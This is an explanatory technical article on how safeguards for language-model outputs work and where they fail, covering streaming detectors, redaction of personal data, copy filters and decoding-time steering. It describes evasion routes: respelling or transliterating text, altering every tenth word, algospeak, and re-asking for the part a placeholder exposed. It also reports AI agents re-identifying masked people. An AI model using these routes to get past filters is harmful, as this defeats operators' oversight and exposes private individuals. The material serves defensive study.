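Frequent checks also require much more computation if the detector rereads the response from the beginning each time. For a 1,024-token response, a check every 32 tokens means reading 16,896 tokens in total, 16.5 times the length of the response. In the Qwen team's comparison, the time this method took rose steeply with response length, while the time taken by Qwen3Guard-Stream, which does not reprocess earlier tokens, grew roughly in proportion to length. Qwen3Guard-Stream's F1 score was about two points lower than that of the version that judges complete responses.

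An operator can close the gap with a *hold-back buffer*, which keeps the newest tokens from the user until the detector has checked them. In the example, 42 tokens are enough and delay the first words by 0.84 seconds. A 100-token buffer delays them by two seconds, compared with 20 seconds for checking a 1,000-token response only once it is finished. After the initial delay, the text appears at its normal speed, and the user gets the end of the response as soon as the last check is complete.

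The other 58 tokens in the larger buffer hold back part of what the model wrote before the evidence was sufficient, which faster checks can't do. StreamGuard and the other detectors in Kavumba and colleagues' timing tests needed 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, while a model writing 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token. Detectors this fast can check every token before it is released, but the user may still see harmful text if the harm builds up gradually.

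ADTGuard, for example, checks each token before release, which added about 2.3 milliseconds per token, or 12% to the total time for a 1,024-token answer. In one test, a user asked for euphemisms to ridicule someone's weight. The model called its suggestions light-hearted and began to list taunts. The risk score rose as the taunts accumulated and crossed the threshold at token 105. ADTGuard withheld that token, which was only a formatting mark, and stopped the response. It had already released 104 tokens, including four of the ten taunts, but it blocked the other six.

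A 100-token buffer would have delayed the display by about two seconds and held back all but the first four tokens. Wei and colleagues chose this case to illustrate success, and it does show that the detector can recognize harmful content written in a cheerful tone. In another of their examples, ADTGuard released all 424 tokens of an explanation of online violence, even though it used phrases like "violent rhetoric".

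The following table applies these numbers to a 500-token answer. The model again writes 50 tokens a second and each check takes 0.2 seconds.

| Arrangement | First words appear | What the user can see when the safeguard acts |
|---|---|---|
| Check the finished response, then show it | After 10.2 seconds | Nothing |
| Check every 32 tokens, no buffer | Almost at once | Everything before the evidence sufficed, and up to 42 tokens more |
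| Check every 32 tokens, 100-token buffer | After 2 seconds | Everything before the evidence sufficed, minus at least the last 58 tokens |
| Show first, check the finished response, withdraw | Almost at once | The whole answer |

If the answer is shorter than the buffer, the user sees nothing until the complete response has been checked. This gives the operator the safety of a full check with only a short wait, because short answers take little time to generate.

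### How false positives add up

Checking every token also gives the detector hundreds of chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless tokens, and one flag stops the response. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false positive in a harmless 400-token response is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 3.9%

If a detector checks every token and independently flags one harmless token in 10,000, it will wrongly stop about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token responses. To stop only 0.1% of harmless 400-token responses, it could wrongly flag no more than about one token in 400,000.

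Wei and colleagues' comparisons suggest that checking a response repeatedly makes classification noticeably worse. They adapted the full-response version of Qwen3Guard to one of their datasets. Its F1 was 93.4 when it judged each finished response once, and 88.1 when it checked the text every ten tokens and a single flag was enough to flag the whole response. For Meta's Llama Guard 4, F1 fell from 92.4 to 85.5. Part of the drop may come from the difficulty of judging unfinished text rather than from the number of checks.

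In practice the errors are correlated. Two neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context, so a detector that wrongly flags one will probably wrongly flag the next. A response about the chemistry of fertiliser may set off a long run of flags, while a thousand cooking recipes set off none. The same number of wrongly flagged tokens then falls on fewer responses. At 0.01% per token, a 400-token response has 0.04 false flags on average. If they come in runs of 20, only about 0.2% of responses are affected, compared with 3.9% if the errors were independent. The figure could never exceed 4%, so assuming independence gives close to the worst case.

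Most users benefit from this clustering, but a few, such as people who write about chemistry or medicine, could hit false positives repeatedly even though the overall rate looks tiny. Operators should therefore measure false positives per response and per subject, because a per-token rate shows neither.

Clustering also affects which remedies work. Qwen3Guard-Stream counts a flag only if the previous token was also classified as unsafe or controversial. If errors were independent, this rule would cut the false positive rate for a 400-token response from 3.9% to about 0.0004%. If they came in runs of 20, the rate would barely change, because every run contains two flags in a row. The rule therefore filters out isolated errors, but not the repeated ones that occur when a detector misclassifies the subject itself.

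Smoothing has similar limits. If a safeguard acts when the average score of the last 16 tokens reaches 0.5, a single score of 1 among zeros won't trigger it, because the average is only 0.06. But if the text turns harmful and every score jumps from 0 to 1, the average takes eight tokens to reach the threshold. Smoothing therefore requires a longer buffer, one that can hold back all eight tokens until the safeguard acts.

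Li and colleagues' *k*-token rule counts harmful tokens wherever they occur in a response. It can catch scattered harm that a rule requiring consecutive harmful tokens might miss, but it also wrongly stops more harmless responses as they get longer. If *k* = 2 and each harmless token has an independent 0.01% chance of being flagged, the rule would stop about 0.08% of harmless 400-token responses and 6% of harmless 4,000-token ones. For long answers, an operator could count flags only within a recent window. Li and colleagues recommend a small *k* for children's services and suggest tolerating more misses in customer service, where needless interruptions annoy people.

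### What commercial interfaces offer

By default, Microsoft's Azure service collects part of a streamed response and runs the content filter on it before releasing it. Developers can switch to an "asynchronous filter", which sends the text immediately and checks it in parallel. According to Microsoft, if the filter removes part of a response, the developer receives the code "content_filter" as the reason the response ended. Testers can use this code to distinguish filtered answers from answers that the model ended itself.

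The buffered mode makes text arrive in bursts. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for developers, treats this as a fault and passes on a fix from users, which is to select the asynchronous filter. Doing so also removes the check before display. The page also offers a safer remedy, a function that smooths the stream in the developer's own software after the filter has released the text.

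Amazon Bedrock gives customers the same choice, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). In the default synchronous mode, the safeguard buffers one or more chunks of the response and scans them before sending them on. In the asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background. Users may see inappropriate content until the scan is complete, after which the safeguard blocks the later chunks. AWS recommends the synchronous mode for accuracy but acknowledges that it adds some delay.

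Developers using Bedrock's agents, which carry out tasks with a model, can also set how many characters pass between checks. The default in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) is 50 characters, or about eight to ten English words. A larger value means fewer checks and bigger chunks. A detector can recognise a slur or a phone number from eight words alone, but rarely a dangerous procedure, so a short interval is safest when the detector also receives the preceding text. NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails checks each chunk together with the last tokens of the previous one. Its "stream_first" setting determines whether users see the text before or after the check.

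An operator can use different modes for different responses. A service could send ordinary responses asynchronously and buffer those to prompts about dangerous subjects, so that only some users wait. This is harder to do for private details, because a phone number can appear in the answer to a harmless prompt, such as one about a barking dog. An operator that wants to mask private details also has to check for them before display. AWS warns that its masking doesn't work in asynchronous mode, where the user may see the number before the detector finds it.

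## Removing parts of a response

Span redaction cuts out part of a response and delivers the rest. Operators use it mainly to hide personal data, because an otherwise useful answer often contains a single private detail. But readers can often work out the missing detail from the surrounding text, and AI models with web search are now very good at this.

### From a flag to an edited response

Suppose an online shop's chatbot summarises a complaint:

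> Jane Doe, a 41-year-old vet in Millbrook, says her order never arrived. Jane wants a reply at jane.doe@example.org.

The shop wants to send the summary to an outside contractor without revealing who complained, so its software first has to find the personal details. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio searches for fixed categories such as names, email addresses and dates. Amazon Bedrock's filter has 31 built-in categories, and customers can add their own patterns, such as the format of a booking number. AWS recommends giving the filter plenty of context, because the same string of digits could be a user ID or an encryption key, depending on the surrounding text.

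Next, the software decides where each detail begins and ends. The email address contains a name, so two detectors may mark overlapping text. Microsoft's Presidio has a setting for resolving such conflicts. If the software masked only the name, the contractor would still see "@example.org", which could identify a small employer. Bedrock's name filter skips names that are part of the name of an organisation or street, so if Jane ran the Jane Doe Animal Clinic, the filter would not mask the clinic's name. The software also has to catch repetitions, like the "Jane" that opens the second sentence.

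Then the operator chooses what goes in the gap:

| Method | The second sentence becomes |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "wants a reply at." |
| Typed placeholder | "{NAME} wants a reply at {EMAIL}." |
| Substitute | "Anna wants a reply at anna.bell@example.com." |

Deletion ruins this sentence. A placeholder keeps the grammar and shows readers, including outside testers, where the safeguard removed something and what kind of detail it was. But if the complaint involved two people, both names would become {NAME}, and the contractor couldn't tell who did what. The substitute reads best, but readers can't tell it is false, so the contractor might write to a stranger. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* also offers encryption, which lets the shop restore the original later with a key.

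Finally, a person or program has to check that the edited response still makes sense and no longer identifies Jane. Bedrock's filter only replaces the detail with a tag, so this check is up to the customer.

The customer also has to know which text the filter covers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025), masking works on both prompts and responses. Masking the prompt is safer in one respect, since the model can't repeat an address it never received. But if the model passes Jane's address to a program that writes a file, the address ends up in the file because the filter does not check that step. If the customer logs requests, the logs keep the original prompt. The diagnostic record that Bedrock returns to the developer also contains the unmasked detail so that the developer's software can use it. This record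 helps an auditor check the filter, but it is another copy of the data to protect.

### Where people and models draw the line

Unlike a phone number, an insult may not have an obvious beginning and end. In the research competition SemEval-2021 Task 5, teams had to find the toxic words in online comments. *MIPT-NSU-UTMN at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a paper by one of the teams, reports that the data contained 10,629 posts and that each system had to list the positions of the toxic characters. The score was F1, calculated from precision (the share of marked characters that were correct) and recall (the share of toxic characters that the system found).

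Character-level F1 is a poor measure of redaction. Suppose the correct span in "You are an idiot" is "idiot". A system that marks "an idiot" has a precision of 5/8 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.77. A system that marks only "idio" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/5, so its F1 is 0.89. The first system scores lower even though it removes the whole insult, while the second leaves "You are an ****t", which readers can still easily understand.

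The human labels were also imprecise. *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports that about 90% of the marked spans matched word boundaries. Others included a stray space, covered a single letter or missed the first letter of a word. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports that spans ranged from one word to 176. A redactor can fix the small errors by always extending a cut to whole words, but no such rule can determine whether one word or a whole paragraph is toxic.

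Later annotators did not agree much better. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, had students label toxic spans in material from several existing datasets. After three rounds of training, their agreement on spans was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, even though the measure gave partial credit for overlaps. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had also reported 0.55, on a slightly different scale. In a third of the toxic texts, the students marked the entire sentence, so removing the span would mean removing the sentence.

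The best model that Atil and colleagues tested was SpanBERT, a small model they trained for the task, which reached an F1 of 0.70. GPT-4o reached 0.65 without special training. It found 79% of the toxic words, but only 55% of the words it marked were toxic according to the annotators. Llama 3.1 70B marked too few words and found only 22% of the toxic ones. Newer models may do better, but no model can match the labels closely when the annotators disagree. An operator could therefore cut single words only where the detector is confident about the boundaries of the toxic text, and remove the whole sentence elsewhere.

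### Redacting harmful instructions

Harmful content is harder to sort into recognisable categories than personal details are. *HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tries to redact harmful content of any kind, including instructions, from a model's responses. Two detectors read the model's activations as it writes. If the first judges the text harmful overall, the second scores each token, and the user sees "[REDACTED]" in place of any token that scores above a threshold.

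The model continues from the original token rather than the tag. This keeps its writing fluent, but the model writes as if the reader had seen everything. A later step may read "use the same amount again", or a closing summary may repeat the hidden detail, and the detector has to catch every repetition. In the paper's formula, the second detector also uses several tokens on each side of the one it scores. During streaming, the later tokens don't exist yet, so a system that follows the formula has to delay its output by a few tokens.

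Mei and colleagues used 4,993 harmful texts for HiddenGuard, 999 of them for testing. GPT-4o marked the harmful segments, and a further step refined their boundaries. Wei and colleagues point out that marking tokens by hand is expensive. But Li and colleagues, who built FineHarm, had rejected the harmful words that a similar model picked out, so HiddenGuard's scores may partly measure how well it reproduces GPT-4o's labels.

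The second detector's F1 was between 0.85 and 0.88 on three guarded models when it had to redact every token of a harmful span. The lowest F1, 0.85 for Mistral 7B, doesn't match the reported precision of 0.93 and recall of 0.87, which would give 0.90. Recall was about 0.87 on all three models, so roughly one in eight harmful spans stayed at least partly visible.

When redacting 90% of a span counted as enough, F1 rose to between 0.90 and 0.96. Mei and colleagues chose this threshold because volunteers agreed that what remained was sufficiently harmless. That is plausible for a long tirade, but a 20-token instruction may still have two tokens left, and those could name the crucial ingredient.

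HiddenGuard also reduced the success rates of five attack methods on Llama 3 8B, from between 12% and 40% for the ordinary safety-trained model to between 1% and 7%. Scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test dropped by at most 1.4 points. The attack figures may be too favourable, though, because an automatic judge could count a response with parts removed as a failed attack even if a chemist could work out what was missing.

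### What the remaining text gives away

Even a perfectly placed cut can fail to hide what it removes. With tags in place of her name and address, the summary still says that a 41-year-old vet in Millbrook complained. Suppose Millbrook has 30,000 residents and one in 2,000 people is a vet. If vets' ages are spread evenly over the 40 years from 25 to 64, the number of people who fit a description is roughly

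population × share with the job × share in the age range

| What the summary still states | Vets who fit |
|---|---|
| A vet in Millbrook | 15 |
| A vet in Millbrook in their forties | About 4 |
| A 41-year-old vet in Millbrook | Usually only Jane |
| A vet in their forties in the surrounding county of 600,000 people | About 75 |

Each of the other 14 vets in town has a 1 in 40 chance of being 41, so the probability that none of them is 41 is (39/40)¹⁴, or about 70%. Bedrock can also mask the age, but it doesn't treat a town's name on its own as an address, and its list has no category for jobs. With the town and job still visible, the customer could be any of 15 vets, and the word "her" rules out the men. The contractor could probably find Jane by checking which of the remaining vets had a recent order. The last row of the table suggests that making the details vaguer would work better.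 A customer's county and decade of age are still useful to the contractor, but they fit many more people.

It is well known from statistical data that a few details can together identify a person. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney's 2000 estimate that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population. Language models have made it easy to exploit such combinations in ordinary prose, where the clues can be much less obvious.

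Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer facts such as their age, income and location. In one illustration, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the person lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. When a commercial tool removed places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers from the comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool removed easy clues but left subtle ones, so accuracy across the tested attributes fell by 41 percentage points for facts that users had stated outright, compared with 8 points for the facts that human labellers found hardest to infer.

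Newer models can search the web and name the person. Wen and Li generated interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, with names already removed. They tested several ways of editing 143 of these interviews, all of which at least one of 12 model set-ups had previously traced to the right person. The edits changed very little text:

| Edit | Characters changed | Average share of interviews identified |
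|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Redacting spans chosen by a trained model | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After masking with Presidio, at least one set-up still identified the person in 122 of the 143 interviews. The clues were mostly ordinary phrases with few names to mask, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a period of time. These people were easier to find than most because they had all published a lot about themselves. This rate therefore does not apply to the general population, but it shows how little masking names protects someone with an online presence.

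The trained model in the table learned from earlier attacks where to cut. Another model marked the phrases behind the searches that had led attackers to the right person. The trained model protected people much better than Presidio but removed six times as much text. Using false facts instead worked about equally well with smaller edits, but some attackers dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False facts can also point to someone else. When an attacker had found the right name in its search results but chose another answer, it usually named a specific wrong person.

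Wen and Li also told the attacking models not to identify anyone, which amounts to asking them to redact their own responses. The models withheld the name in 989 of 1,716 attempts, but in 58% of those they still gave distinguishing details about the person. A filter for people's names would not have changed one response in which the model wrote that it was withholding the identity for privacy, then described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named two institutions where this person worked.

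Closing these gaps loses information. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tests a system called AURA on 53 interviews with real people whom search agents had already identified. AURA uses a model with web search to list the facts that could identify the speaker. It then rewrites the text repeatedly until a model can no longer infer those facts, compares the result with the original to see which spans changed, and generates several replacements for each span. It picks the version that reveals the least, breaking ties in favor of the one that retains the most information.

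Depending on the attacking model, Presidio left 26 to 40 of the 53 people identifiable, and the main version of AURA left 0 to 7. Presidio kept 95.6% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve, compared with 72% to 76% for AURA. A method that replaced words at random under a strict mathematical privacy guarantee protected everyone but kept none of the information. AURA is suited to preparing stored text for release, since running a search agent and several rounds of rewriting on every chatbot reply would be impractical.

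What to remove also depends on what the user already knows. If someone asks where Jane Doe lives, the safeguard has to remove the address, because masking her name doesn't help when the user supplied it. A filter that checks only the response can miss a disclosure like "She lives near the old mill" because, as with a mosaic prompt, part of the information is elsewhere, in this case her name in the user's question.

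### Copied text

A filter against copying compares the response with an index of existing texts and acts when a run of identical words is too long. If the limit is ten words, changing every tenth word avoids every match and leaves 90% of the text intact.

Ippolito and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023). They built a filter that blocked tokens during writing to prevent a model from reproducing any long exact match with its training data. The model still produced near-copies when the style of the prompt was changed slightly, and sometimes even when the prompt was unchanged. Staab and colleagues cite this research as evidence that people can often recover approximate versions of memorised text.

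Looser matching can catch copies that have been slightly altered. In a copy with every tenth word changed, half of all five-word runs still match the original, because each stretch of nine unchanged words contains five of them. A filter that flagged any response in which more than, say, a fifth of the five-word runs match one source would catch this copy and still let a review quote a sentence or two. But it would miss translations and thorough paraphrases, which share almost no runs with the original, and it would produce many false positives on legal texts and standard recipes.

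Commercial filters for copied text usually block or label the output instead of cutting out the matching words. By 2025, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot let users either block suggestions that matched public code or see them with references to the matching code. Microsoft's Azure service offered filters for known material, such as song lyrics and news articles, that developers could set to block or label a response. For code, a reference may be more useful than a redaction, because the programmer can check whether the licence allows copying, while a program with the matching lines removed probably won't run.

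### Broken sentences, altered meaning and faulty code

Redaction can also make a harmless sentence dangerous. Suppose a detector treats drug quantities as harmful, and a warning becomes "Do not take more than [REDACTED] tablets a day". The reader no longer learns the limit, but the tag at least shows that something is missing. If the software instead deletes the number and smooths the grammar, the warning becomes "Do not take more tablets", which might sound like advice to stop treatment.

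Fluent rewriting makes such errors harder to notice. When human raters compared passages that AURA had edited with the originals, they found the original easier to read in only 9% of pairs. They judged 87% of the edits faithful to the original meaning, but a reader who sees only the edited text cannot tell which ones are not. Typed placeholders may therefore be better for medical or legal answers, even though they look clumsy.

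In code and data, a tag can cause a failure. Bedrock's filter looks for personal details in code too, including in variable names and comments. In JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, masking the number in `"phone": 5550142` produces `"phone": {PHONE}`. This is not valid JSON, so a program that tries to read the file will stop with an error. Putting quotation marks around the tag makes the file readable again, but a program that expects a number may still reject it. In some Python strings, `{NAME}` is replaced by the value of the variable NAME, and the program crashes if no such variable exists.

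A file broken by a removal is easier to detect than a changed meaning, because the operator can run the edited file through the software that would normally read it. If the software can't read the file, the safeguard can put a dummy value of the right type in the gap, such as a phone number from a range reserved for fiction. For prose, the nearest equivalent is to ask another model whether the edited answer still makes sense, which takes time and can also go wrong.

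### Respelling

Social media users have long worked around word filters. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 by communities that encouraged eating disorders. Instagram had blocked searches for some of their tags and put warnings on others. The users responded with altered spellings, which became more complex over time. Posts with these variants attracted more participation and support than posts with the original tags had, and they expressed more self-harm and vulnerability. The restrictions may not have caused all of this, since the most committed users were probably the ones who learned the new spellings. But a filter that matched only the original tags would have missed the variants.

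Users later developed "algospeak", a vocabulary of altered or invented words for getting past automated moderation. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators about it, and many used it for subjects they thought TikTok restricted unfairly, such as sexuality. Adding every new code word to the filter would therefore block legitimate speech along with the speech the filter was meant to stop.

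A single chatbot user can try to evade redaction by asking the model to put hyphens between the letters of a name or write a phone number in another alphabet, and the model may comply. A detector that judges meaning handles these changes more reliably than a list of words or number formats. The operator can also convert text to a standard spelling before checking it. However, a placeholder shows the user exactly which part of a response triggered the safeguard, while a refusal reveals only that something did. The user can then ask for just that part again in a different form. Operators can make this harder by checking later responses for any detail they have already redacted in the same conversation, including in other spellings.

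## Steering the model while it writes

Decoding-time steering influences which tokens the model generates, whereas redaction removes text it has already generated. Steering suits streaming because it acts before a token reaches the screen. But few tokens are harmful in themselves, so a steering method has to estimate whether each one is likely to lead to harmful text.

### The ideal distribution and the token rule

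Imagine every response the model could write to a prompt. Strike out the unsafe ones and keep the others in their original proportions. The result is the model's own distribution restricted to safe responses, and it is the ideal for steering. If *P*(*w*) is the model's probability for a complete response *w*, the restricted probability of a safe response is

*Q*(*w*) = *P*(*w*) / *P*(safe)

where *P*(safe) is the combined probability of all safe responses. Unsafe responses get zero. A safe response that was twice as likely as another is still twice as likely.

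Because the model writes one token at a time, the operator needs a rule for single tokens. Under *Q*, the probability of a token *t* is proportional to the combined probability of all safe responses that continue with it. That equals the model's probability for *t*, multiplied by the chance *s*(*t*) that the response stays safe if the model carries on normally afterwards. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

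*Q*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) × *s*(*t*) / Σ *P*(*u*) × *s*(*u*)

The sum runs over every token *u* that the model could choose.

Suppose a model opens its response with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. The continuation is safe 10% of the time after A and always safe after B. The rule multiplies these probabilities, giving A a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Dividing each weight by their total of 0.19 gives new probabilities of 47% for A and 53% for B.

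A cruder method forbids unsafe tokens only when they are about to appear. Neither opening is unsafe, so A keeps its 90%. After A, the method forbids the continuation the model would choose nine times out of ten and forces the other one. If the user asked how to break into a flat and A is "Sure, the first step is to", the forced continuation might be "ring the doorbell". Both methods produce only safe responses, but the cruder one makes this strange answer almost twice as common as it should be.

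The operator could also get the ideal mix by generating complete responses and discarding the unsafe ones. In this example, that would take about five attempts on average (1 / 0.19).

### Why constrained text can turn odd

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, studied this problem for grammars, sets of rules that define well-formed text. Software usually enforces a grammar by *masking*, which at each step gives zero probability to any token that would make a valid text impossible. Masking keeps every other token, however improbable its valid continuations are. In the token rule, this amounts to replacing *s*(*t*) with 1 whenever *s*(*t*) is above zero.

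Park and colleagues asked a model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without constraints, about 90% of its strings did. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model assigned 0 and 1 about equal probability as the first digit, and the grammar allowed both. But after a 0, the only valid string was 00000, which doesn't end in 1 and to which the model assigned an extremely low probability.

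In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model assigns equal probability to all five-digit strings, of which 17 are valid. Each valid string should appear 1/17 of the time, but masking produces 00000 half the time. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to faster systems that draft several tokens and then verify them.

Computing the ideal exactly is impractical because *s*(*t*) depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues instead start with ordinary masking and record how much probability led to dead ends in each text the model generates. Estimates based on these records approach the ideal as the samples accumulate, though sometimes very slowly. In 2,000 attempts at one programming task, their method produced 1,588 correct solutions, compared with 12 for masking. On another task, where the estimates had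 barely improved, it produced 69, compared with 363 for masking. A chatbot usually answers a given question once, and on the first attempt this method is no better than masking.

Özgü and colleagues do the learning in advance, generating 1,000 unconstrained texts for each grammar and training a small model to predict from the grammar checker's state whether a text will end up valid. Multiplying the token probabilities by these predictions brought the output four to five times closer to the ideal than masking did, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions. It took at most 1.25 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model while the constraint is active.

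The shortcut works for grammars because the checking software already tracks which brackets are open and which words can follow, but no such software tracks whether an answer is becoming harmful.

Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that constraints can force a model to generate highly improbable tokens. After an error, their method sometimes backtracks several tokens, whereas masking replaces only the last one.

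### Banned tokens and grammars

A list of banned tokens is the simplest hard constraint. It takes almost no compute, but a word often has several tokens, such as one with a capital letter and one without, and the model can usually also spell it from smaller tokens. Banning all of those smaller tokens would block harmless words that share them.

A phrase ban can block only the token that would complete the phrase, so most of the passage is already written by the time the ban takes effect. Ippolito and colleagues tested a filter against copied text that worked in a similar way, and the model still produced near-copies.

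Grammars are more useful, provided that the legitimate outputs form a small, known set. If a clinic's assistant can output only a department and an appointment time, it can't give dangerous dosage advice, whatever the user types, though it could still choose the wrong department. The model may also never finish its output, because a grammar can let it keep opening brackets until it reaches its length limit. The bigger drawback is that the clinic has to give up open conversation, since nobody can write a grammar that accepts every harmless answer and rejects every harmful one.

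### Safety rules for generated code

Program code is a middle case, because some of its faults have exact definitions. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) enforces three rules while a model writes programs in C. The program must not follow a pointer (a stored memory address) that may be empty, divide by a number that may be zero, or read a variable that has no value yet.

For each candidate token, the system translates the unfinished program into logical formulas with blanks for the missing parts. A solver then checks whether any way of filling the blanks would obey the rules, and if none would, the system rejects the token. In one example, the program began with a line that stopped it if a list called `arr` was missing, and the system later allowed the model to write `arr[` to read an entry. When the researchers deleted the opening line, the system rejected the bracket.

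Maghera and colleagues tested the system on 77 programming tasks with the model CodeLlama-13B, using three settings for the randomness of its choices and limiting each check to five seconds:

| Result of the check | Share of checks | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Token rejected | 39–46% | 0.001–0.002 seconds |
| Token approved | 31–39% | 1.1–2.0 seconds |
| No answer in time | 22–25% | 5 seconds |

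If a model writes 50 tokens a second, approving a token would typically take roughly 55 to 100 times as long as writing it. Many of the timeouts came in the middle of an expression. After the single letter `i`, the solver has to consider every expression that begins with *i*, but once the statement is complete, only one remains. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the ends of statements, which is much faster.

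When a check timed out, the system accepted the token and relied on a later check to catch any fault. If the later check found one, any of the tokens accepted in between could have caused it, and the system could not go back and replace them.

Some openings also led to dead ends, as A usually does in the example. If the system rejected `arr[`, the model could still turn `arr` into a harmless test of whether the list existed. But once the model had written the asterisk that tells C to follow a pointer, it had to name a pointer that was safe to follow, and these attempts almost always failed.

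Maghera and colleagues give examples of the system working but don't report how many faulty programs it prevented. They also leave out a full model of computer memory, so the system cannot guarantee that a program uses memory safely. The three rules cover faults in a program but not its purpose, so well-written malware would satisfy them all.

### Early forms of classifier guidance

For harm in ordinary language, a classifier has to supply the estimate of *s*(*t*). Researchers developed several ways to use one in 2020 and 2021, mostly to make models less toxic. PPLM adjusts the model's internal states at each step to lower the toxicity that a classifier predicts from them. GeDi combines the model's token probabilities with those of a second, smaller model. DExperts raises the probability of tokens that a small "expert" model rates as likely and lowers the probability of those that an "anti-expert"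 trained on toxic text rates as likely. FUDGE is the closest to the token rule. It uses a classifier to estimate from the unfinished text how likely the finished text is to have the desired property, and multiplies each token's probability by that estimate.

These methods reduced toxicity but did not eliminate it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) generated 25 continuations for each of thousands of prompts and measured the share of prompts for which an automatic scorer rated at least one continuation toxic. PPLM lowered this share from 44% to 25% for harmless prompts, and from 87% to 76% for toxic ones. A much simpler method, which generated up to four continuations and kept the first that a classifier scored as clean, reduced the shares more, to 5% and 31%. DExperts gave uneven results when *UniDetox* (2025) tested it on several later models.

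### Value-filtered decoding

Steering can also spoil responses that would have been safe anyway. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) try to limit this in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. They define the *value* of a partial response as the probability that it will end up safe if the model continues normally, which is the same as *s*(*t*). Their rule removes every next token that would leave the value below a threshold *c* and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

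Several earlier methods instead multiply each token's probability by *e* raised to the power λ × value, where λ sets the strength of the steering. In the A/B example, A has a value of 0.1 and B a value of 1, so the methods give these results:

| Method | Opens with A | Opens with B | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| Ideal | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| Masking | 90% | 10% | 0% |
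| Value filter, *c* = 0.05 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Value filter, *c* = 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Exponential weighting, λ = 2 | 60% | 40% | 33% |

The filter doesn't reproduce the ideal mix at either threshold. With *c* = 0.05 it behaves like masking, and with *c* = 0.5 it also removes the safe responses that start with A. Its advantage is that it doesn't change a response if every token stays above the threshold. Exponential weighting changes the probabilities at nearly every token, and in the experiments the competing methods altered every response.

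With exact values, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs has an upper limit. If a prompt leads to a safe response with probability *p*, the limit is

*c* / (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Suppose 10% of the responses to a prompt would be unsafe and the threshold is 0.3. A response that drops below the threshold has less than a 30% chance of ending safely, so at least 70% of the responses that drop must end up unsafe. Since only 10% of all responses are unsafe, at most 10% / 0.7, or 14.3%, can drop. Fewer than 30% of those would have been safe, which is at most 4.3% of all responses, or 4.8% of the safe ones, matching the formula. For several prompts, the limit is the average over their safe responses.

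A real classifier only estimates the value, so this proof does not apply to it directly. Einbinder and colleagues instead set the threshold from data. They took the safe responses among 1,000 held-out examples and recorded the lowest score each one reached. To disturb at most 5% of safe responses, they chose a threshold that only about 5% of these scores fell below. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier needs a low threshold and catches less harm. The guarantee assumes that live traffic resembles the held-out examples, and it applies only on average over all traffic, so the rate may exceed 5% on some subjects.

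At each step, the system draws a token from the model and checks its value. If the token fails, the system draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest value. In tests on a public dataset of conversations, 84% of the responses were harmless without steering. With the filter, Einbinder and colleagues measured the following:

| Limit on safe responses disturbed | All responses changed | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
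|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.8% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 69 |
| 25% | 36.4% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65 |
| 45% | 55.8% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 62 |
| 65% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57 |
| 85% | 87.2% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 45 |

The strictest limit did not improve safety, even though the filter changed a sixth of the responses. Originally safe responses should account for at most about 4 percentage points of that sixth (5% of 84%). The other 13 or so must have come from the 16% that were unsafe, so the filter apparently intervened in most of the unsafe responses without making them safe. It swapped a token, and the model then produced the same harm in a different way. Blocking those responses outright would have removed roughly four-fifths of the harmful ones and about 5% of the safe ones. This estimate is rough because the figures come from samples of a few hundred prompts, but it suggests that a detector accurate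 enough for blocking may be of little use for gentle steering.

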